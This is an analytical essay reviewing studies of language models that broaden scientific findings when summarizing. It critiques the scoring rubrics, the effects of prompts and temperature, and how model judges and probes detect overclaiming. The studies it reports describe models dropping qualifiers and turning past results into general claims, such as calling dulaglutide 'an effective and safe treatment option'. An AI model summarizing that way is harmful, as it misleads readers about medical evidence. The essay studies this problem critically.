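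Experiments with readers have had mixed results. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) found no difference in how widely readers applied headlines such as "Exercise helps teens" and "Exercise helped teens", while Peters and colleagues found that the past tense lowered readers' ratings of how widely a claim applied by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. A change of tense may therefore widen a claim a little for some readers, but neither result justifies weighting it as heavily as the loss of a patient group.

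The past tense can mislead as well. Peters and colleagues asked participants which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, and one participant objected in a free-text answer that "was effective" could mean a treatment "used to be effective but now it is not". Among the human participants, 64 per cent chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", with similar preferences across levels of expertise. Only 16 per cent chose the past tense and 6 per cent the plain generic.

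The 2025 rubric counts the most popular of these wordings as an overgeneralization when the source is in the past tense. One of its published examples is LLaMA 3.3's sentence beginning "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". If most scientists and laypeople think a wording is the proper way to report a single finding, its grammar is weak evidence that a model has misreported the source, though people may prefer a wording that is too broad.

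Generics also vary in how much they claim. Cilleruelo, Allaway and colleagues (2025) collected 2,873 generic and quantified sentences from real texts, each with its context, for *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* About 20 per cent of the generics they analysed expressed only weak generalizations, and generics depended more on context for their meaning than sentences with explicit quantifiers did. A scoring rule that treats every generic as a broad claim will therefore misclassify some of them.

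### Abstracts that were already broad

Under these rules, a model could broaden only 92 of the 200 abstracts, 80 of them medical and 12 from the multidisciplinary journals. The older models' rates more than double when calculated over those 92 alone. With the basic prompt, LLaMA 2 broadened 47 per cent of them, GPT-4 Turbo 45 per cent, GPT-3.5 25 per cent and Claude 2 11 per cent. Claude 2 also narrowed 12 per cent of the other 108, so it changed the label about equally often in each direction, which looks more like noise than bias.

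Because of the ceiling, the rubric misses some real changes of scope. GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 summaries with the basic prompt, but only 41 of its summaries counted as specific overgeneralizations. At least ten of these 51 summaries must therefore have come from abstracts that already counted as "generalized" for some other reason. The minimum is also ten for LLaMA 2, eight for GPT-3.5 and three for Claude 2. For example, an abstract that concludes "many patients benefit" counts as generalized because the sentence is in the present tense, even though it isn't a generic. A summary that drops "many" broadens the claim but doesn't add to the error rate.

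Tense may partly explain the difference between the journals, since Peters and Chin-Yee note that leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results. If the label depends mostly on tense, the gap between 20 generalized abstracts in medicine and 88 elsewhere reflects house style at least as much as the breadth of the findings. A model that wrote every summary in the present tense would then be counted as overgeneralizing on 80 of the medical abstracts and 12 of the others, even if it kept every qualifier in all 200.

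The rubric probably overstates the error in medicine, because it counts a change of tense alone as an error, and understates it elsewhere, because it excludes abstracts that were already in the present tense. Correcting only one of these problems would change the rate without making it more accurate.

### Should the source be the standard?

Grawitch makes a broader objection in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, arguing that the study compares summaries with the abstract, the most compressed and cautious part of a scientific paper. Researchers routinely go further in the discussion section, where they connect a result with earlier work and explain why it might matter, and readers expect a summary to do some of the same. He objects that the rubric counts every step beyond the abstract's wording as an error, with no way to distinguish an exaggeration from a reasonable inference. He accepts the results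 as evidence about fidelity to a text but not as evidence that models distort science.

Peters and Chin-Yee concede part of this. They describe broad claims as an essential part of science when the evidence supports them, and they acknowledge that the public wants to know what results mean for people now. But they argue that when someone asks only for a summary, the summary should be judged against the original text, so any change in the breadth of its claims is a fault, whether or not the broader claim is true. The original researchers may have kept their conclusion narrow for good reason.

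Peters and Chin-Yee have the better argument about fidelity. A user who wants interpretation can ask for it, and a model can put it in a separate sentence that makes clear where the source's claims end. The objection about abstracts doesn't apply to the 600 summaries of full-length articles, because those articles included their discussion sections. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also wrote for readers who needed to use the findings, and the conclusions in their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles'. Part of the gap between the experts and the models could still be grammatical, if *Journal Watch* writers habitually use the past tense.

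But this defence shows only that a broader claim is an error, not that a present-tense sentence is broader. Grawitch's criticism still holds on that point.

Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably find the same kinds of generalization. He presents this as an anecdote, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because the paper's main conclusion is already in the present tense ("Our results indicate a strong bias"). A summary of it probably could not have counted as a specific overgeneralization under the study's rules.

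Taking the source as the standard is a limitation because sources can be too broad themselves, and a perfectly faithful model would repeat their overgeneralizations. An article in Stuff (2025) describes a review of more than 500 studies from leading medical journals, in which over half generalized beyond the populations they had studied. More than 80 per cent of those generalizations were generics, and fewer than 10 per cent came with any justification.

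### Other ways to score the same sentence

Other existing methods of comparing a claim with its source would produce different results for LLaMA 3.3's sentence calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes.

One method is to test whether the source entails the summary, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the summary. Before 2025, researchers often used classifiers trained on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailed, contradictory or neither. They now increasingly ask a language model to judge. *Averaging Bias* does this with a strict rule, and the dulaglutide sentence fails it. The sentence would fail even without the word "safe", since beating a placebo for 26 weeks at two doses doesn't entail being effective in general. But a strict judge would also reject a summary that changed only the tense, because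 a past result doesn't guarantee a present one. A single verdict on the sentence also doesn't show which word caused the failure.

Graded comparisons, like the one Wührl and colleagues made of news reports and tweets, provide more detail because they score certainty and generality separately. Under this scheme, the dulaglutide sentence is more general but equally certain. The 2025 rubric doesn't make that distinction, though human annotators find it hard to agree on such grades. The newer five-point scale from Singha Roy and colleagues combines certainty and generality, so it would probably record some smoothing in the dulaglutide sentence without showing that only the scope was smoothed.

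Labels for claim strength usually range from no stated relation, through correlation and "may cause", to outright causation. The dulaglutide trial's conclusion and its summary would get the same label, because both present better blood sugar control as an effect of the drug. However, these labels would catch ChatGPT-4o's change from "was associated with" to "lowers" in the diabetes example. The 2025 rubric counted that summary only because it used the present tense. It would have passed "lowered", which also turns a correlation into a cause.

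Research on exaggeration in press releases uses similar labels. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a 2016 study by Sumner and colleagues on exaggeration and caveats in press releases and health news. Such studies look for particular faults, such as stronger causal language, advice that the paper doesn't give, and results from animals applied to people. A coder might count "treatment option" in the dulaglutide sentence as implied advice but would find nothing else to count, even though the doses, comparator and period are missing. The automatic classifiers in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* are more recent, but they also focus on certainty and exaggeration rather than on lists of lost qualifiers.

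The most adaptable method is a checklist of questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a description of the task into general concepts, such as accuracy or attribution, and write questions about each. A model then scores the text from 1 to 10 on every question. The researchers average the scores within each concept, and a small neural network trained on English examples converts the averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. They designed the system to work in other languages without new human labels.

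In a test on news summaries in eight languages other than English, this approach averaged 74.9 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50. Asking the same model directly for a verdict scored 70.1. The best competing checklist, RocketEval, in which a stronger model writes yes-or-no questions for a weaker one to answer, scored 72.0. The gain is useful but modest, and asking directly worked better in Burmese. These figures measure faithfulness in general, and a checklist built from broad concepts such as accuracy may not include a question about a missing time limit.

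A checklist for scope would need more specific questions. The Stuff article suggests four that statements like "the treatment is effective" leave open: for whom, how many, compared to what, and under what conditions. A scorer would check each question against the source and the summary, and count a loss only when the source answers it and the summary doesn't. The dulaglutide sentence identifies the patients but omits the placebo comparison, the doses, the 26 weeks and the other treatments. A further question about added claims would catch "safe". DeepSeek's sentence about bariatric surgery loses nothing on the same questions, yet the 2025 rubric counts both sentences as one overgeneralization each.

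## How much depends on the prompt and the settings?

Some models' rates changed a great deal with the prompt. On the 100 medical abstracts, DeepSeek's overall rate was 26 per cent with the basic prompt and 67 per cent when Peters and Chin-Yee told it not to introduce inaccuracies. With the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 11 to 4 per cent. Temperature also mattered, at least for the models whose temperature the researchers could set. But none of the prompts asked a model to keep the limits on a claim, so the study can't show whether asking for that would work.

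### Three prompts and six models

Six of the ten models summarized abstracts under all three prompts. The step-by-step prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of prompt wording. The accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table gives each model's overall (net) rate on the medical abstracts.

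| Model | Access | Basic | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | API | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | API | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Website | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Website | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| DeepSeek | Website | 26% | 48% | 67% |

The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, but DeepSeek's rate rose by 22 points and LLaMA 3.3's fell by 13.

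The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The p-value was 0.020, just below the study's threshold of 0.025. As with the other odds ratios, the rate itself rose by a smaller factor than the odds. Averaged over the six models, 53 per cent of summaries of medical abstracts had generalized conclusions with the basic prompt and 64 per cent with the accuracy prompt. Without DeepSeek, the average rose from 54 to 60 per cent. LLaMA 3.3's rate could not rise much, because it had already broadened most of the abstracts that could be broadened.

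Small differences for a single model may be noise, since three runs of ChatGPT-4 on full articles gave uneven results. Retests on abstracts were steadier and didn't differ significantly, but Claude's seven-point fall is still too small to show that the accuracy prompt helps it. DeepSeek's 41-point rise is much too large to dismiss as noise.

### Why might asking for accuracy backfire?

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an explanation from psychology. People who try to suppress a thought, such as a pink elephant, can find that it comes to mind more often, an effect called ironic rebound. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies might likewise make them more likely. They say this is untested and warn against treating models as if they were people.

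The analogy is weak in one respect, because telling someone not to think of a pink elephant mentions the elephant, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't mention broad claims or the present tense. It is hard to see why the word "inaccuracies" would lead a model to write "is effective" instead of "was effective".

The results from the step-by-step prompt are a bigger problem for ironic rebound. That prompt gave the models nothing to suppress, yet DeepSeek's rate rose by 22 points, over half as much as it rose with the accuracy prompt. ChatGPT-4o's rose by 10 points, two-thirds as much as with the accuracy prompt. For these two models, the cause is more likely to be something both prompts share than the mention of inaccuracy.

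A simpler possibility is that the accuracy prompt doesn't mention the scope of claims. "Dulaglutide is effective in youths with type 2 diabetes" is arguably true, so a model could write it without introducing what most people would call an inaccuracy. This explains why the instruction might not help, but not why the rate of overgeneralization went up.

A prompt that sounds more demanding could also lead a model to add a formal closing sentence, such as "In conclusion, the study demonstrates that the drug is effective". One such sentence makes the whole summary count as generalized, even if the rest keeps every qualifier.

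The counts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo fit this explanation better than a general widening of claims. With the accuracy prompt, the number of summaries (out of 200) that moved from past to present tense rose from 23 to 33 for GPT-3.5 and from 41 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. The number that turned a description into advice roughly doubled, from 3 to 7 for GPT-3.5 and from 5 to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo. But the number that introduced a generic stayed at 31 for GPT-3.5 and fell from 51 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo.

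Part of the apparent backfire in these two models was an improvement. They narrowed 17 conclusions that were generalized in the source with the basic prompt, but only 6 with the accuracy prompt. Keeping a broad conclusion broad is faithful, but the odds ratio of 1.90 still counts it as a generalized conclusion. The two models produced 27 more summaries with generalized conclusions under the accuracy prompt, and 11 of the 27 came from this drop in narrowing.

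DeepSeek's increase can't be explained this way. It broadened 29 medical abstracts with the basic prompt and 67 with the accuracy prompt, while the number it narrowed fell only from 3 to 0. The published tables don't divide DeepSeek's changes into tense, generics and advice, so we can't tell how many of the 38 additional cases lost a real limit on scope.

A small experiment could separate these explanations by changing the wording one part at a time:

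- "Be accurate" could replace "do not introduce any inaccuracies". Ironic rebound should disappear, because the new wording names nothing to avoid.
- "Do not broaden the findings" names scope but is still a prohibition. If rebound is the cause, it should make overgeneralization worse. If the accuracy prompt failed because it didn't mention scope, this one should help.
- Every prompt could require exactly one sentence for the main result. If the backfire then vanishes, an added closing sentence was probably responsible.

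The researchers would also need to count missing qualifiers, because a rise that appears only in verb tense would be an artefact of the rubric.

### What does the temperature result show?

The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 per cent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Only 400 of the 4,300 abstract summaries were generated at temperature 0, enough for two models to summarize all 200 abstracts or for four to summarize the medical ones. Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature only through the API, which excludes ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and the two newer Claude models. The models tested at 0 must therefore be among GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2, Claude 2 and LLaMA 3.3. The tables of results by model cover only temperature 0.7 and the websites, so the paper gives the effect as a single figure for all the models tested at 0.

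This figure is relevant to the training explanation because of how temperature works. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add to one. Temperatures below 1 therefore favour words that were already likely, and at 0 the software takes the most likely word.

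Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most probable wording more often, whichever wording that is. Suppose that after "weekly dulaglutide" a model gives "improved" a probability of 60 per cent and "improves" 40 per cent. It will write "improves" about 36 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0. If the probabilities are reversed, it will write "improves" about 64 per cent of the time at 0.7 and always at 0.

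The odds of a broad claim were lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If preference tuning had made the broad claim the most probable output, temperature 0 should have produced at least as many. This suggests that, for the models tested, the broad version was not usually the most likely one, and that many of the broad claims at 0.7 came from randomly sampling less likely words.

The inference has limits, because tuning could raise the probability of a broad wording from 5 to 40 per cent without making it the first choice. Training would then cause most of the broad claims that users see at a temperature of 0.7, even though they vanish at 0. The software also picks one word at a time, and picking the most likely word each time may not produce the most likely sentence. A small early difference, such as opening with "The study found" rather than "This study shows", can determine the tense of everything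 after it.

The size of the effect raises another doubt. With the basic prompt at temperature 0.7, 70.5 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of all 200 abstracts had generalized conclusions. If the odds were 76 per cent lower, the rate would be about 36 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the abstracts themselves. The real fall would probably be smaller, because the regression estimates odds for a given abstract rather than for the whole set. But a drop close to that size would mean that the model was narrowing many conclusions as well as broadening fewer. A lower score at temperature 0 may therefore reflect a general shift towards the past tense, with the summaries mentioning no more doses or time limits than before.

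There is less evidence from newer models, and it is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues found that humans remained more faithful than models when the decoding temperature changed. Their linguistic results, including the models' lower count of modifiers per noun phrase, were the same at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. These results don't contradict the 2025 finding, because the study did not measure scope separately and a model at 0.3 still sometimes chooses less likely words. But they suggest that a modest reduction in temperature won't close the gap in faithfulness between models and humans.

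### Websites and direct access

The company behind a chat website usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about tone, length and format, before the user's message. The user doesn't see this prompt or the temperature, which the company also chooses. OpenAI has not disclosed the exact temperature for ChatGPT, though many people assume it is 0.7. DeepSeek doesn't disclose its website's setting either, but its API documentation lists a default of 1.0. Researchers who use the API can choose the temperature and, in most cases, write the system prompt themselves or leave it out.

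These differences make the prompt results harder to interpret. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the two models whose rates rose most with the accuracy prompt, were both tested through websites, while the rates for the three models tested through APIs rose by only 4 to 12 points. The larger increases might be due to the models, the hidden instructions, or the way those instructions combined with the accuracy prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee used new accounts or switched off the memory feature so that earlier chats wouldn't influence the summaries, but they couldn't control the companies' own settings.

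The odds of overgeneralization did not differ significantly between the websites and the API at a temperature of 0.7. This is weak evidence that the two are equivalent, because the estimate is compatible with odds anywhere from 59 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher on the websites.

GPT-4 Turbo allows a closer comparison because the researchers tested it through both the API and the website. On full articles, its odds ratio against the originals was 2.8 through the API and between 4.5 and 9.0 in the three website runs. Chance may account for some of the gap, but all three website runs were worse. A user who reads that a model is faithful should check whether the test used the same product they use.

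### Prompts that name what to keep

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction telling the model to use the past tense, but they did not test it. Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* repeats the advice for a wider audience. The instruction would not prevent the loss of qualifiers, and it could make some summaries too narrow, because many abstracts state their conclusions in the present tense. Telling the model to keep the source's tense would avoid the narrowing.

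Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tested other kinds of detailed prompt on six models, including LLaMA 3.3 70B, using eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. They compared the bare instruction "Summarise:" with six alternatives. One asked for a concise abstract, and another asked for one with headings from Background to Conclusion. The other four kept the bare instruction but repeated one or two sentences from the source at the end of the prompt. These sentences were either chosen at random or picked by a program as the closest in meaning to "result", "method" and "conclusion".

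Repeating sentences significantly increased the overlap in wording between the summaries and the abstracts, and repeating randomly chosen sentences also did so. This suggests that a model reuses more of the source's wording when some of it appears twice in the input. Repeating a conclusion with all its qualifiers might therefore help to preserve them. But Jaaouine and King measured overlap in wording, not whether the summaries kept the scope of the claims, and a summary can share nearly all its words with the source while omitting "through 26 weeks". The study also used only eight abstracts, all from one field, so it is only a pilot for the idea.

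In 2026, Liu and colleagues used prompts that come closer to a real instruction about fidelity. For four of their five document collections, they told the models not to introduce information absent from the source. The human summaries were still more faithful, even when the researchers varied how specific the prompt was, asked for step-by-step reasoning or had the models correct their own work. Careless prompting alone therefore does not explain the gap.

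Even so, a model told not to add information can still leave out qualifiers. For example, it can shorten "improved blood sugar control through 26 weeks" to "improved blood sugar control." Adding the word "safe" to the dulaglutide summary breaks the instruction, but omitting the doses, comparator and time limit does not.

A prompt meant to preserve a finding's scope might ask the model to state the main result with the source's population, dose, comparison, period and numbers, to keep the source's tense and any words such as "may", and to add no recommendations. Such a prompt is sensible, but the studies described here don't show how well it works. A fair test would give the same models the same abstracts at the same temperature, with and without the extra instructions, and count how many of the source's qualifiers the summaries keep. It would also need to check for invented qualifiers, since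 a model told to give a comparison may make one up when the source has none.

### What a user can do

Asking a model to be accurate is not enough. In 2025, DeepSeek produced far more generalized conclusions when asked to be accurate. Naming the qualifiers to keep will probably work better because it asks for the information that tends to disappear, and it adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. Users can also ask the model to quote the source's main conclusion word for word before summarizing it. The quotation has to be checked against the original, but that takes less time than checking a paraphrase, and any missing limits are then easy to see.

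People with API access can set the temperature to 0, as Peters and Chin-Yee recommend for important work. Their advice to use Claude models, or older ones such as GPT-3.5, is harder to follow now because it is based on models from 2025 and earlier. For a decision about treatment, none of these steps replaces reading the source's conclusion and checking who was in the study, what it compared and how long it lasted.

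## Can models tell a faithful summary from a fluent one?

People who say that language models confuse fluency with fidelity could mean several things. A model may be unable to tell that "patients improve" claims more than "patients over 60 improved", in which case it should fail when asked to check. It may pass that check and still write the broader sentence, which would only be detectable by comparing its checks with its own summaries. Or the people and programs that score summaries may be confusing the two, in which case their scores should rise when a summary is more fluent and barely change when it omits a qualifier.

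### How models rate generic claims

Peters and colleagues put the same questions about generics to people and to models. They took 18 one-sentence findings, nine from psychology and nine from biomedicine, and wrote each as a bare generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Each participant saw six findings in each form and rated how widely each finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The human participants were 192 laypeople, defined as having at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the public websites.

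Participants rated how widely findings applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Across all participants, the past tense lowered this rating by 0.36 points and a hedge lowered it by 0.30. The past tense raised credibility ratings by 0.05 points, and hedges lowered them by 0.14.

Ratings differed more between groups than between wordings. The table shows how much higher or lower each group rated generics than laypeople did.

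| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Peters and colleagues raise the possibility that models overuse generics in summaries because they rate generics as too credible. Their figures give this little support. ChatGPT-5's extra point of credibility was nearly the same for generic and past-tense versions, so it rated the findings as credible whatever the wording. Some of those ratings may also have been right. DeepSeek often justified its answers by citing related research, and a great deal of research supports findings such as the benefit of statins.

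The ratings of scope, meaning how widely a finding applies, are more informative. Both models lowered these ratings less than laypeople did when a finding changed from generic to past tense. A rough calculation from the published coefficients gives a fall of about a quarter of a point for laypeople, three-quarters for psychologists and almost nothing for either model. Hedges, which reduce certainty, lowered the models' scope ratings about as much as they lowered laypeople's. The models may have missed a difference in scope between the two tenses, but that difference may also have been small, since both versions of a sentence named the same people and left out the same conditions.

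The survey's final question was about the best wording for a finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 26 of its 50 responses (52 per cent), compared with 6 per cent of the people. DeepSeek chose it in only 2 (4 per cent), and otherwise chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" (28) or the past tense (20). One of ChatGPT-5's explanations was that hedging can "dilute the message" and make it harder for non-experts to interpret.

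This is evidence that ChatGPT-5, when shown the options side by side, often chooses the broad and certain wording and gives readability as the reason. It is much weaker evidence about how the model writes summaries. The question included no source text, so no answer could be faithful or unfaithful to it. The fifty answers also came from one model, so they show how consistent it is and don't count as fifty independent results. And the model's explanation of its choice may not describe what happens when it condenses an abstract.

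DeepSeek almost never prefers a generic, but an earlier version often broadened medical abstracts in the 2025 tests by Peters and Chin-Yee. The change of version may matter, and part of the contrast comes from the scoring. The 2025 rules count the "study suggests" wording as generalized, so under them 30 of DeepSeek's 50 choices would count as generalized, as would all 50 of ChatGPT-5's.

### Checking claims against their evidence

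Most tests of models as judges combine every type of unfaithfulness in one score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests scope and certainty separately. The researchers had one model make a small edit to a claim, such as widening the population or deleting a hedge. A model from a different family checked that nothing else had changed. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then decided whether the edit made the claim go further than the evidence allowed. That left 246 edits that a majority confirmed as overclaiming.

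Seven models from other families then graded the claims. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts, using a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict the same on at least 90 per cent of harmless edits, such as changes to formatting or word order. On average, the judges changed their verdicts on 32 per cent of the 246 overclaiming edits, whereas an ideal judge would change its verdict on all of them.

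| Edit | What it changes | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | 45% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 45% |
| Conditions removed | Scope | 38% |
| One observation restated as a standing property | Scope | 36% |
| Population widened | Scope | 30% |
| Intensifier added | Certainty | 24% |
| Hedge removed | Certainty | 21% |
| Harmless edits | Neither | 6% |

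Chen and colleagues count the removal of conditions as a change in strength, and report that the judges responded to 38 per cent of scope edits and 26 per cent of strength edits. This report counts it as a change in scope, because the claim then covers situations that the researchers did not study. Moving that row to scope leaves the scope figure at 38 per cent and lowers the figure for certainty to 22 per cent. The judges were therefore better at detecting widened scope than raised certainty, but they still missed about six in ten scope edits. The dulaglutide summary, which left out the doses and the 26-week limit, is closest to the row for removed conditions.

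Among the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 63 per cent of the scope edits under the original grouping, and Llama 4 Scout to fewer than 10 per cent. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so the average probably understates what the strongest current models can do. Some misses may also reflect the grading scale, since a judge that gives both versions a 3 cannot record a slight difference between them.

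The human labels also bear on the 2025 rubric. The annotators confirmed nearly all the edits that strengthened a quantifier, but only 26 of the 45 that restated an observation as a standing property, usually by changing the tense or the modal verb. They mostly agreed with one another about the latter edits, and often agreed that the edit had not broadened the claim.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues predict that asking for accuracy narrows a summary's scope but raises its certainty, which would explain why the accuracy prompt backfires. They offer this explanation in the abstract, but report in the body that they have not measured it.

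Other studies also find that models struggle to catch subtle overstatement, though in less detail. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark on turning scientific papers into policy briefs, found that models often labelled overstated claims as fully supported and were not very sensitive to the scope qualifiers in the paper. *Averaging Bias* reports better results for sentence-by-sentence checking. One annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and Qwen3-32B disagreed with 10 to 14 per cent of those labels, depending on the benchmark. The older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with up to 29 per cent.

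The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to. A judge can reach a low rate of disagreement on ordinary summaries by passing the many plainly faithful sentences. Every edit that Chen and colleagues counted as overclaiming slightly overstated an otherwise accurate claim, as overgeneralized summaries usually do. *Averaging Bias* does not report scope errors separately, so we can't tell from its figures how many of the missed sentences contained them.

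Labels in existing benchmarks can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), human reviewers re-examined cases where a model's verdict differed from the benchmark's label, and they sometimes agreed with the model. Published detection rates may therefore be somewhat too low. This affects the study by Chen and colleagues less, because three people labelled its edits from scratch.

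### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state might contain information that a claim is unsupported even when its output doesn't indicate this. As a model processes or generates text, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which represent the text so far. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether a text is faithful. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contained information about faithfulness in some form.

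In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave four small open models a source, a question and a finished response, and asked whether any part of the response lacked support. For comparison, they trained a probe on the hidden states of the same four models to detect unsupported content. They tested both methods on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked unsupported passages. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with unsupported content gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

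When asked for a verdict, the models scored between 0.418 and 0.728, while probes of their hidden states scored between 0.879 and 0.894. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry information that the stated verdicts do not. The probes did worse on summaries alone, at 0.770 to 0.838, than on question answering or turning data into text, and response length did not explain the difference.

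The gap between probing the models and asking them probably overstates how much ability they have beyond what their answers show. The probes learned from 15,090 responses that people had labelled under RAGTruth's rules, while the models had no such examples when asked. A text classifier with under 400 million parameters, trained on the same responses, reached 0.864 without access to any of the four models' hidden states. Most of the probes' advantage could therefore come from training on the benchmark's labels.

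The probed models also read responses they had not written, so these results don't show that a model's hidden states mark its own errors. Evidence on that question conflicts. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) probed Mistral 7B on its own responses, and a simple probe scored only 0.543 to 0.574, barely better than guessing. The paper concludes that the model doesn't "know" when it is making things up. But the probe used four evenly spaced layers, and the useful signal may be concentrated in another one. Rathmayr and colleagues list three earlier methods that used the internal states of the LLaMA models that wrote the responses, with reported scores of 0.803 to 0.824 on the same benchmark.

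Another possible warning sign, which can be checked without access to hidden states, is disagreement between repeated answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt and grouped them by meaning, on the theory that a model's answers vary when it is making something up. On a set of financial summaries, all ten responses fell into one group in 99 per cent of the cases with fabricated content. For GPT-5.4, the standard version of the method scored 0.492 on these summaries, no better than guessing, and the best of the 13 methods they tried scored 0.750.

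That could mean that the model repeats the same error every time, or that the grouping is too coarse. Two summaries counted as having the same meaning if a program rated them as similar enough overall, and it would probably rate a summary with "through 26 weeks" as very similar to one without it. A method that compares whole summaries may therefore miss the small differences in wording that determine whether a summary overgeneralizes.

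None of these studies of internal signals reports scope errors separately. RAGTruth's annotators marked passages that the source did not support. This method works better for invented facts than for missing limits, because an omission leaves no words to mark. The probes' high scores are evidence that models represent something about unsupported text, but it is still unknown whether they also represent the omission of a population or time limit.

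### From detecting an error to avoiding it

A model that can sometimes spot an overgeneralized claim may still often write one. When someone asks the model to check a summary, they are asking it to compare two complete texts. A plain request for a summary doesn't mention the limits on a claim, and the model has to choose its wording one word at a time.

To demonstrate this gap cleanly, a study would need to have the same model write a summary and then judge whether its own claims were broader than the source's. The judges in the study by Chen and colleagues graded sentences that other models had edited, and the models in *Grounding Probes* read responses that other models had written. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that human summaries were still more faithful than models' summaries after the models had corrected their own. If the models had been good at finding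 and repairing their own errors, their summaries should have become as faithful as the human ones. But this result doesn't show which step failed, and it covers faithfulness in general rather than scope.

Models can also overcorrect when they are told to calibrate their claims. *CalBrief* (2026) tested models on 16 small collections of research papers, with 96 conclusions that people had labelled for the strength and scope of the evidence. Models given an explicit policy for matching claims to evidence became systematically too cautious. The benchmark is a small pilot, but the result suggests that a model can respond to such an instruction by weakening all its claims, without identifying which ones go too far. Fewer overgeneralizations under the instruction would therefore not prove that the model had learned to tell an overly broad claim from a justified one.

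### Do judges and readers favour fluent summaries?

Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models, when judging text, gave inflated scores to outputs resembling what they would have written. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which studied short summaries of hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some model judges marked too many errors and others too few.

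Liu and colleagues tested for such a bias by having their five models judge the summaries as well as write them. They removed each model's verdicts on its own work and averaged the rest. The model judges ranked the human summary above a given model's in 70 to 95 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the human raters did. They also gave the human summaries higher marks for faithfulness and informativeness, but rated several models as equal to or slightly better than the human writers on coherence and conciseness. These judges therefore did not simply reward fluent or model-written text. Including the self-judgments, however, reversed the order of human and model for some models and some qualities.

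The human raters showed the same split between content and form. Liu and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies often found model summaries as good as human ones or better, because those studies asked readers for a single overall preference and fluent writing can make weak content harder to notice. Their results only partly support this, since their raters still put the human summaries first when ranking overall quality. Scoring faithfulness separately may have made the raters pay more attention to it. The human summaries in earlier studies may also have been poor, such as the opening sentences of news articles that older datasets used as summaries.

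The advantage for human writers also depends on whether the checker accepts facts from outside the source. In SciNews, the collection closest to science communication, human summaries scored below the models' average when automatic checks used only the source, but their scores recovered when the checks allowed outside facts. By the definition of fidelity used here, the models therefore did better on SciNews, at least according to the automatic checks.

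Readers without the source can judge a text only by how it appears. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of research abstracts: the original, one edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the same model wrote from the full paper. The readers could not reliably tell which was which, but were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited versions best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones worst.

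This suggests that polish can raise trust without any check on fidelity, because the readers rated the abstracts themselves, not how well they matched the papers. It does not show a preference for machine writing as such. Akpinar and colleagues did not measure whether the edits had broadened any claims, so the most trusted versions may have been faithful.

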